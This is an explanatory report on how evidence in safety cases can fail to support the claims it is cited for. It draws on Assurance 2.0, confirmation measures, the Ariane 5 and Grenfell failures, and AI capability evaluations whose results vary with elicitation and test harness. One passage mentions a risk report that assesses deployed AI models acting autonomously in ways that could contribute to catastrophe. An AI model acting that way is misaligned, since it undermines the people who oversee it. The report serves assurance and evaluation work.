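# Evidence that does not support the claim it is cited for in safety cases

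## What is a safety case, and where does evidence enter it?

A safety case is an argument, laid out step by step and backed by evidence, that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for reactors, aircraft, trains and other systems whose failure can kill people, and in several industries a regulator has to accept the case before the system goes into service. Many writers use the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. It requires the argument to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A signalling system that is safe on one railway line may be unsafe on another with faster trains, so a safety case for the first line does not show that the system is safe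 on the second.

Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for an argument that a system will work as intended in some respect, such as safety or security. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) uses the terms this way in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which covers a notation described below.

### Who writes safety cases

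The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the explicit argument to the 1970s, when developers were first required to explain how a system's design, together with the checks and tests they ran during development, makes it safe.

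European regulators had mostly asked developers to comply with prescriptive safety codes, but by 2003 they expected developers and operators to argue for themselves that their systems were acceptably safe (Kelly, 2003, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*). This matters for evidence because an inspector enforcing a code can check whether the developer ran the listed tests, whereas in a safety case the developer chooses the tests and somebody has to ask whether they were the right ones.

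Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report in *Safety Cases* that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain now need a safety case before the authorities will approve them. Feakins and colleagues add car makers, healthcare and high-rise buildings to the list.

AI developers came to the idea much later. According to Feakins and colleagues, interest took off in 2024. Two groups of researchers (Clymer and colleagues; Buhl and colleagues) proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models, largely because other dangerous industries already used them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on safety cases and published sample arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues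 (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They added that most of this activity is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

Anthropic's risk reports, for example, resemble safety cases but are not called that. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They described the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later take on. Anthropic took on those obligations in the third version of its policy and published the first report under that version in February 2026.

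Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months. The report covers all the models the company has in public use, plus some that it uses only internally, and in it the company must set out its reasoning from the evidence to an overall level of risk. A system card, by contrast, is the report that an AI company publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) consists mainly of eight numbered claims, some split into sub-claims, a layout that a rail engineer would recognise.

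The same engineer would notice that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than a regulator, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcome the reports as a gain in transparency, but point out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older field, think AI researchers have borrowed the basic idea of a safety case and left out much of the practice. In aerospace, a safety case starts with the design and stays in use until the aircraft retires, and tests are one of several kinds of evidence. AI safety cases, they argue, mostly come after development and justify deployment on the grounds that the developer looked for problems and found none. If that is right, an AI safety case depends more on test results than an aircraft's does,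 and a test that has little to do with the claim weakens it more.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement in the case that is either true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide from Adelard, the firm that devised one of the two common notations, gives examples as broad as "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation" and as narrow as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is a test result, analysis, record or document that the author cites to support a claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

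A safety case for a whole system starts from one broad claim. The author keeps splitting it into narrower claims until each is small enough for a report to support directly. For example, "The system is acceptably safe to operate" might rest on a claim for each hazard that the designers have dealt with it, and each of those claims might rest on an analysis or a set of test results. Evidence therefore enters at the bottom of the structure, and careful reasoning higher up cannot make up for weak support there.

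Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing this structure. A rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A circle, called a "solution", holds a reference to an item of evidence. A parallelogram, called a "strategy", describes the reasoning that leads from narrower goals to a broader one. Other shapes record context, assumptions and justifications.

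Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), Adelard's notation, has fewer kinds of element and expresses much the same thing. The author writes a claim, a description of the approach (for instance, "argue by considering safety of subsystems") and a pointer to the evidence. Adelard allows the author to omit the description and link the claim directly to what supports it if the approach is straightforward or the audience already understands it. Feakins and colleagues, however, criticise one sample AI case for resting a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

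In GSN, an author who draws an arrow from a goal (a claim) to a solution (an item of evidence) asserts that the evidence is sufficient to establish that the claim is true. That assertion can be wrong, and SCSC says explicitly that the notation documents an argument without establishing its truth. A diagram can follow every rule, with each branch ending in a solution, and still cite a sound report for a claim the report does not support.

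### Trustworthy evidence and relevant evidence

A reader checking one of those arrows has to find out whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether it bears on the claim at all. The first depends on things like whether the testers followed the procedure and whether the figures in the report match what happened. Hawkins and colleagues ask for both, and call them "trustworthy", by which they mean free from flaw, and "appropriate". In their example, a component has to withstand certain operating forces, and the evidence is the results of stress testing. The reader needs to know that the testers carried out the stress test faithfully and that a stress test of that type can show what the claim states.

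Hawkins and colleagues also list reasons why software testing may fail to support the claims it is cited for, and the list mixes the two problems. Evidence is untrustworthy if the results were corrupted between collection and analysis, or if the test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether an outcome was correct, was faulty. But the list also includes testers inadvertently testing a different version of the system, in which case the results may be accurate but don't describe the software the claim is about.

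Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. A defeater is a recorded doubt that, if correct, makes a claim, an inference or an item of evidence fail. They gathered defeaters from six safety arguments and sorted them into seven categories, with faults of relevance in one category and doubts about the validity of evidence in another. Their example of a fault of relevance is concluding that a small drone can receive a signal in the air because it can receive one on the ground. This inference can fail even if nothing was wrong with the ground test.

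A flawed test is not always easy to distinguish from a test of the wrong conditions. Gohar and colleagues include a test of maximum wind speed that left out turbulent winds among their doubts about validity. It could equally be called an accurate test of the wrong conditions, and they acknowledge that their categories overlap. Still, the two problems need different remedies. A laboratory can correct a botched test by repeating it properly, but repeating the drone's ground test, however carefully, would only improve knowledge of reception on the ground.

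The second problem is called a relevance gap, which is a mismatch between what a piece of evidence shows and the claim it is cited for. From here on, this report discusses relevance gaps, mostly those where the evidence is otherwise sound.

### Testing the system and testing the argument

Testers run a system to learn new facts about it, while reviewers of its safety case take the reported facts more or less as given and judge whether the claims follow from them. A reviewer might conclude, for instance, that a certain result does not support a certain claim. The two jobs require different materials and often different people.

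Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of its August 2026 report. They call their review relatively lightweight and disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any part of it, though the published review has no redactions. Anthropic's policy likewise asks outside reviewers questions they can answer without interacting with the model: whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong the reasoning is, and which key claims they disagree with.

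Hawkins and colleagues propose that developers do some of this work themselves by accompanying the safety argument with a separate "confidence argument". In it, developers would explain, link by link, why a sceptical reader should accept that the evidence or the narrower claims are enough. For each item of evidence, they would have to explain its relevance as well as its quality.

By reading the documents, a reviewer can compare the claim only with what they record about the test. If the test report omits the software's release number, the reviewer cannot tell from reading it that the test used the wrong release.

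### An invented example

Suppose a company is about to deploy release 2.1 of an AI model. In this release the model has code execution, meaning that it can write a program, run it and read the output. The company's safety case contains the following claim:

> Release 2.1, given code execution, cannot break into a defended office network without human help.

The company cites a test of the previous release as evidence. Its staff gave release 2.0 a set of puzzle-style security questions, without access to code execution, and the model solved 30% of them. In GSN, the claim would go in a rectangle and the test result in a circle, with an arrow between them. The author presumably reasons that a model that fails 70% of security puzzles is a long way from breaking into a real network, but nobody has written that reasoning down.

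Suppose also that the result is entirely trustworthy. The staff marked the answers correctly, the model had never seen the questions before, and anyone who repeats the test gets 30% again. The claim and the evidence still differ in three ways. One is the configuration, meaning exactly what the staff tested, including its tools, settings and surroundings.

| | What the claim is about | What the company tested |
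|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The model with code execution | The model without code execution |
| Property measured | Ability to break into a defended office network without human help | Ability to solve puzzle-style security questions |
| Version | Release 2.1 | Release 2.0 |

The claim may still be true, and a different test might show that Release 2.1 cannot get into such a network. But the company cites this result as evidence for the claim, and it has not yet given a reason why a reader should accept that the result supports it.

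## What makes a piece of evidence support a claim?

The company in the example presumably had a reason for citing its puzzle test, though nobody wrote the reason down. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this kind of reason a "warrant", a general statement that entitles people to draw one sort of conclusion from one sort of fact.

In Toulmin's example, somebody claims that a man called Harry is a British subject. When a listener asks "What have you got to go on?", the speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. The listener may accept this and still ask "How do you get there?" The answer is a rule that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject.

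More facts about Harry would not answer the second question, because the listener could ask it again about each new fact. A birth certificate and a sworn statement from the midwife would prove where Harry was born, but they would not give a listener who doubts the rule about nationality any more reason to accept the conclusion. The speaker has to establish the rule separately, here by pointing to the law.

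Toulmin observes that people state their facts but usually leave out their warrants, the rules that connect those facts to a claim. This does no harm when everyone knows the rule, but in a safety case the author and the reader may have different rules in mind, or the author may never have had a definite one.

Warrants also differ in strength. Some justify concluding that a claim is necessarily true, and others only that it is probably or presumably true, with exceptions. The company's unwritten warrant is that the network is safe if a model fails the puzzles. This justifies "presumably" at best, and one exception is that a model might fail the puzzles only because it could not run code.

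### From the measured claim to the useful claim

Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, gives the warrant a fixed place in the argument. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two steps that an author normally needs to bring in a piece of evidence. The first, called evidence incorporation, goes from the evidence to a claim about "something measured", which describes what the evidence is. The second goes from that claim to one about "something useful", which describes what the evidence means for the system. The author has to write a justification for each step.

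Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing. The measured claim is that the testers wrote their tests from the requirements, and that those tests exercised the program's decisions to a standard used in the aviation industry. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. A reader can accept the measured claim without seeing why the useful claim should follow. Whoever writes the safety case therefore cites what Bloomfield and Rushby call a theory, a separate document in which specialists explain how this kind of testing works, what it can establish and under what conditions. The writer must also show that those conditions hold for this program.

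The company's argument, written out in the same way, would look like this:

- **Evidence:** the report on the puzzle test.
- **Measured claim:** release 2.0, without code execution, solved 30% of the puzzles.
- **Useful claim:** release 2.1, given code execution, cannot break into a defended office network without human help.

The first step is about as secure as such a step can be. The second needs a theory that connects one release's puzzle score to what the next release, with more tools, can do to a real network, and the company has no such theory. Relevance gaps usually occur in this second step, between the measured claim and the useful one. The gap is easy to overlook when the author leaves out the measured claim and draws a single arrow from the report to the useful claim, because a reader who has confirmed that the report is accurate may assume that it also supports the useful claim.

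Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of argument templates for autonomous vehicles and drones, advise safety case writers to connect evidence only to a claim that is an agreed fact, and to spell out any further inference elsewhere in the case. A reviewer can check this by asking whether someone who rejects the whole safety argument would still accept the claim directly above the evidence. If not, the writer has probably combined an agreed fact and a further inference in a single step.

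Sometimes nobody has a theory that connects the evidence to the claim. Researchers who verify neural networks often prove "pointwise robustness", which means roughly that small changes to one input do not change the network's output. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that such a result does not support a claim that the vehicle as a whole is robust. The proof may be correct, but there is no accepted way to infer from it that the vehicle is robust.

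Writing out the measured claim can also reveal that the author has misdescribed the evidence. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. It had counted the bullet holes in damaged planes and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the obvious measured claim, that the fuselage suffers the most damage of these parts, is about damage, while the useful claim is about survival. Anyone who tries to connect the two claims soon notices that every plane in the sample had survived. The figures therefore showed that a plane could take many hits in the fuselage and still return. Planes with as many hits in the engines were missing from the count, so Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, recommended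 armouring the areas where the returning planes had the fewest holes.

### Would the evidence look the same if the claim were false?

A written justification can sound convincing and still be wrong, so Bloomfield and Rushby also test whether the evidence discriminates between the claim and its negation. If the testers would probably have got the same result with the claim false, the result gives little reason to believe the claim.

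Bloomfield and Rushby first applied the test to a case without numbers. A developer claims that its test oracle (its means of judging test outcomes) is sound. Its evidence is that staff extensively validated the oracle against the previous version of the system. The test is to ask how likely the same results would have been if the oracle were unsound for the current version. The requirements have changed a little since then, and an oracle that mishandles only the changed requirements would have done just as well on the old ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value unless the developer can say more about how the oracle works and which requirements depend on which. That is a little harsh, since the old results are still some evidence about the unchanged requirements, but it is right about the changed ones.

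With numbers, the test is a ratio. Write C for the claim, E for the evidence and P(E | C) for the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it should not change anyone's mind. Evidence with a ratio above 1 favours the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it.

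Suppose an engineer claims that a machine always shuts down within two seconds of an alarm, and gives this a probability of 0.70 before any test. A machine that meets the claim has a 95% chance of passing the planned test, because the timing equipment occasionally misfires. The engineer could run the test with the machine idle or under full load. Slow shutdowns occur mostly under heavy load, so a machine that fails the claim would still pass 80% of the time when idle, but only 10% of the time under full load.

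Suppose that 700 of 1,000 machines meet the claim and the other 300 are too slow. In the idle test, 665 of the good machines and 240 of the slow ones pass, so the claim is true of about 73% of the 905 machines that pass. A pass therefore raises the engineer's probability for the claim from 0.70 to about 0.73. In the test under load, the same 665 good machines pass but only 30 slow ones do, so the claim is true of about 96% of the machines that pass.

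Both test reports would correctly include the result that the machine shut down in time. The tests differ in what a slow machine would have done, which a reader can't tell from the result and which test reports seldom cover.

An observation that seems to support a claim can be evidence against it. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) repeats an example by the statistician I. J. Good about the claim that all ravens are black. Good imagines two worlds. One has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Suppose a bird picked at random is a black raven. A black raven is about ten times more likely to be picked in the second world, where the claim is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.1 and the observation counts against the claim.

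### Three measures of support

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the probability of a claim given the evidence, written P(C | E), can be high even when the evidence contributes nothing to it. If an engineer was already 95% sure of the claim and the test was irrelevant, P(C | E) would still be 0.95. Philosophers have proposed many "confirmation measures" that try to isolate the contribution of the evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using them in assurance cases.

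John Maynard Keynes proposed one in 1921:

$$\text{Keynes}(C,E) = \log \frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C)}$$

The log-ratio measure of support divides the claim's probability after the evidence by its probability before, then takes the logarithm. The logarithm gives irrelevant evidence a score of zero and evidence against the claim a negative score.

Eells's measure, from 1982, uses the same two probabilities and subtracts:

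$$\text{Eells}(C,E) = P(C \mid E) - P(C)$$

The third comes from wartime codebreaking by Good and Alan Turing, and is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{Good}(C,E) = \log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

It also equals the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true. The figures below for the two shutdown tests use base-10 logarithms.

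| | Idle test | Test under full load |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim after a pass | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.19 | 9.5 |
| Keynes | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Eells | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Good | 0.07 | 0.98 |

All three measures favour the test under load, though they do not always agree. Evidence that raises a claim's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 scores higher on Keynes's measure than evidence that raises it from 0.50 to 0.90, but lower on Eells's. Bloomfield and Rushby are not worried by this because assurance needs strong evidence, and they expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong. They see more value in the different questions an assessor has to consider when using each measure. With Keynes's, the assessor considers how sure they were of the claim before and after seeing the evidence. With Good's, they consider how likely the result would have been if the claim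 were false. Good's seems the most useful for finding relevance gaps, since an assessor can't answer that question without imagining how a system that fails the claim would perform in the test.

The measures should be applied to the useful claim. Bloomfield and Rushby show why with a playing card. If someone draws a card and reports that it is an ace, the probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, which is strong support on any of the measures. The report does not support the claim that the card is red, even though the ace of hearts is red. Half the cards in the pack are red and so are half the aces, so the probability is one half before and after the report. Evidence can therefore strongly support one claim and be irrelevant to another that follows logically from it. An author who measures how well the evidence supports a claim low in the argument, and then reasons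 upwards, may reach a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

### The dispute over the numbers

In the shutdown example, the result depends on an estimate of how often a slow machine would pass the idle test. An engineer who wants the test to count as evidence could put that estimate at 10% instead of 80%, and the calculation would then give 0.96.

Graydon and Holloway (2016) make this objection and several others in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Working at NASA, they reviewed twelve methods for calculating how much confidence a whole safety argument deserves from ratings of its parts. They found no trustworthy source for the ratings. Industries keep figures on how often a pump or a valve fails, but comparable data on how well a kind of evidence supports a kind of claim is not generally available. Most of the methods rely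 on expert judgement, and none of their proposers offered much evidence that the experts' figures were good enough.

Graydon and Holloway then altered the proposers' own worked examples to look for implausible answers, and found some for nine of the twelve methods. For two of the others, the papers had no example they could replicate, and for the third, the example did not suit the exercise. In one case they extended an argument to cover 21 hazards, then cut the rating of the evidence about one hazard from 0.80 to 0.05. The rating of the overall safety claim fell from 0.80 to 0.77, which was still acceptable under the method. When they relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the rating fell to 0.08. With another method, lowering trust in the completeness of the hazard analysis from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's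 safety from 90% to 86%.

Some of Graydon and Holloway's examples are relevance gaps that the calculation does not detect. One method averages several factors with equal weight, and only one of them is suitability of context, so a reader might accept a claim on evidence from an entirely different system. Another method assesses a hazard log with four questions, including whether the checker was independent of the author and whether there is information on staff competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who are known to be incompetent but work independently and keep good attendance records. The answer to every question is yes, since a long record of failure is also information on competence, and the method yields very high confidence in the log.

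They add that numbers can make the problem worse, because readers may trust a calculated figure more than a verbal judgement based on equally little evidence.

These results apply most directly to methods that combine ratings across a whole argument. A confirmation measure covers only one piece of evidence and one claim, and here Graydon and Holloway are closer to Bloomfield and Rushby on one point than the dispute suggests. Graydon and Holloway criticise three of the methods because they rate evidence by itself. They argue that an item may support one claim better than another, and that its strength only makes sense in relation to a particular claim. Confirmation measures do rate evidence in relation to a particular claim, but the complaint about unreliable inputs still applies to them in full.

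Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the doubt that people can judge such probabilities at all. The best-known reason for the doubt is an experiment about a fictional woman named Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. Most people think it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the explanation that people are judging confirmation, or how well the description supports each statement, and the description does support the part about feminism. If so, people have a natural feel for the weight of evidence but confuse it with probability when asked for a probability, which is a difficulty for a method that has to collect both.

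The questions are useful even without numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that in most cases they do not advocate putting figures on the measures, and that it already helps to think about them informally, in terms such as low, medium and high. In the test oracle example, nobody estimated a probability, but asking whether an unsound oracle would have produced the same results led to the question of whether the requirements had changed.

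For assessors who want something in between, Bloomfield and Rushby offer a verbal scale from "certain" to "very surprised" and assign a number to each phrase. If evidence moves an expert from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9), its Keynes score is 0.26, which they describe as rather lukewarm. That may well be lukewarm support for a safety claim, but the score is a poor guide to this because even complete certainty would score only 0.30 from a neutral starting point. A reader who didn't know this could easily misjudge the figure, and Graydon and Holloway were worried about this sort of mistake.

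Confidence figures for a whole safety case remain harder to defend. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods Graydon and Holloway examined went wrong because they tried to judge whether the argument was sound and how much confidence it deserved at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, people first judge soundness by reading the justifications, then calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. The original calculation multiplied the confidence in all the parts together, so deleting a branch of the argument, including its evidence, raised the result. Bloomfield and Rushby argued that such a deletion would break the logic and force the safety case's author to revise the rest, but in August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommend the calculation for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a replacement that takes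 account of how the safety case's author divided up each claim.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the older calculation on part of a sample argument that an AI model lacks the ability to do serious harm in cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in that part's main claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, and they doubted that anyone could reach such levels when judging uncertain future events. They also had language models supply the estimates in place of experts, so that outsiders could reproduce the figures. This leaves the harder problem of whether the figures are accurate, since, as Graydon and Holloway had already remarked, a method that always answers "medium" is perfectly repeatable. Still, Barrett and colleagues found that working through the estimates could improve the safety case even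 though the estimates were hard to justify.

The evidence so far supports using the questions in safety cases more than it supports using the scores. A reviewer may find a gap that the author missed by asking what the test would have shown if the claim were false, but learns mainly what the author believes from a score of 0.98.

### True claims without support

Suppose a reviewer convinces the company that its puzzle test has no bearing on whether release 2.1 can break into an office network. The reviewer has removed a reason to believe that the model can't break in, but has given no reason to believe that it can. Philosophers call this undercutting a claim. Rebutting the claim would require separate evidence, such as a trial in which the model got in.

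In Assurance 2.0, when a claim low in the argument turns out to be false, the claim above it becomes "unsupported". The method does not allow the higher claim to be marked false on those grounds, because that would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, if Harry was born in Bermuda, he is a British subject, but if his birth certificate proves to be a forgery, he may still be British for another reason.

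A relevance gap can be hard to argue about because a developer who is told that a claim lacks support may answer, perhaps correctly, that the claim is true. Experienced engineers often have good grounds for confidence before any test, from the design or from years with similar systems. If their confidence comes from these sources, the design analysis or the operating record is the evidence, and it belongs in the safety case, where a reader can examine it. If the safety case cites an irrelevant test instead, the reader can only take the developer's word for the claim.

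There is also a practical danger, because a claim that is true today may become false when the system changes. The engineer whose machine shuts down promptly might fit a new controller that is slow under load. If the safety case rests on the idle test, the new machine has an 80% chance of passing when the engineer repeats it, and a pass would make the case look as sound as before.

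## When does a test of one configuration say little about another?

With the old controller, the machine shut down promptly whether it was idle or busy, so an engineer who had tried both would have had good reason to use only the easier idle test. With the new controller, whether the machine shuts down promptly depends on the load. How much one part of a system matters can depend on the other parts, so a test result describes the whole configuration rather than any single part. An engineer who tests the old controller under load and the new one when idle has tested every part, but still doesn't know how the new controller performs under load.

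For an AI model, the configuration includes its standing instructions, how long it may reason before acting, what information it keeps between steps, which programs it can run, how many attempts it gets and which filters block its output. It also includes the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model during a test and carries out the model's actions.

### A guidance unit from an earlier rocket

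On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) focuses on the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement so that the main computer can steer the engine nozzles. The developers had taken the unit, and particularly its software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and it had never failed in this way on an Ariane 4 flight.

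One part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more to realign the sensors. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

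This software calculated a number that grew with the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large and the unit's computer shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit was running the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not happened.

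The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they reasoned that each was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were right about the variable that failed for Ariane 4, which could not build up enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds to cause the error. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data.

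The supplier had tested the unit against environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5. But nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Engineers could have run such a test on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. The board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault.

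At another facility, engineers simulated many complete Ariane 5 flights, but with a software model in place of the unit. The project team had originally planned to include the real unit but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered it fully qualified by its own tests. The two sets of tests therefore covered the real unit and the new trajectory separately but never together. A checklist of parts and conditions would still have shown every item as covered.

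The board accepted that there were valid technical reasons for leaving the unit out, such as that the test signals would have been less precise than real measurements. But it saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests, or earlier flights on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5.

### Cladding tested in another form

The tests of the cladding on Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017, were for product certification, in which an independent body confirms that a product meets certain standards. Although the tests were not part of a formal safety case, customers and certifiers still had to draw conclusions about a wall from the results. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) details how this went wrong.

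The inquiry had already found that the cladding panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. The panels, which Arconic sold as Reynobond 55 PE, had a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Such panels can be riveted flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell Tower, folded into shallow trays, called cassettes, that hang on hidden rails.

In December 2004, a French testing organisation ran fire tests on the riveted and cassette forms of the panels for Arconic. The riveted panels achieved Class B in the European system. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off too much heat. Arconic kept telling customers that both forms were Class B. When the British Board of Agrément (BBA), whose certificates many UK customers relied on, asked for fire data on the panels in 2007, Arconic sent only the riveted result.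 The inquiry concluded that the company had deliberately and dishonestly concealed how much the fixing method mattered.

The BBA had enough information to notice a problem, so dishonesty does not explain everything. The French classification report stated that Class B applied only to the riveted form. The BBA's project manager thought the fixing method was irrelevant because the BBA was certifying the panel as it left the factory. The inquiry called this view fundamentally unsound. Nobody installs a panel in that state, the European test only works on panels prepared for fixing, and the certificate's statements about fire would cover both fixing methods. Even the riveted result was a poor guide to riveted panels in use, because the 2004 test left an air gap of at least 50 mm behind the panel, whereas later tests used a more realistic 20 mm. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed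 for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* reports that, by December 2014, a French laboratory had rated the riveted form Class C and the cassettes Class E.

Celotex made the tower's insulation from a combustible plastic that official guidance generally kept off high-rise buildings. Inside Housing explains that such insulation could still be used if a complete wall containing it passed a large-scale test. Celotex's wall passed in May 2014. Housing Today reports that the inquiry found that this wall contained fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical positions, and that the test report did not mention them. Celotex eventually withdrew the test and admitted that the wall it had tested differed from the one in the report. A careful reader could have caught the mismatch over the cassettes from the documents, but not this one, because the documents did not describe the wall that was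 actually tested.

### The setup around an AI model

AI developers often test a model to show that it cannot do something dangerous. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to use prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to draw out everything the model can do.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025) gives examples of weak elicitation. Meta had argued that its tests ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in one of its models. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set of them the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the model did not in fact have dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's claim was true even though the 5% score did not support it.

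Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of whether a model could do AI research and development. It had given the model one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

Some simple arithmetic shows why attempts matter so much. If a model solves a task in a fraction p of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

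$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it once in ten tries, because somebody could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher. Whether a test should allow several attempts depends on the claim it is meant to support. Several attempts are appropriate if the claim is about a programmer who can run each answer and keep the one that works, but not if it is about a burglar whose first mistake sets off the alarm.

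Differences between setups can also change scores much more than differences between models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had already measured a score of 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman thinks it should have explained why.

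Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little about their elicitation for a systematic study. The examples show how large the effect can be, but not how common it is.

The nonprofit ARC Prize has measured the effect more carefully on ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other, called the provider adapter, uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The scores below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for one model at different levels of reasoning effort.

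| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort has a large effect with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. A tester who used only the adapter would have concluded that the effort setting was unimportant, much as the engineer with the old controller would have concluded about load.

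In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using the adapter. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. Comparing Gemini's adapter score with Claude's standard harness score would put Gemini about 16 points ahead, but Gemini was more than 30 points behind when both used the standard harness.

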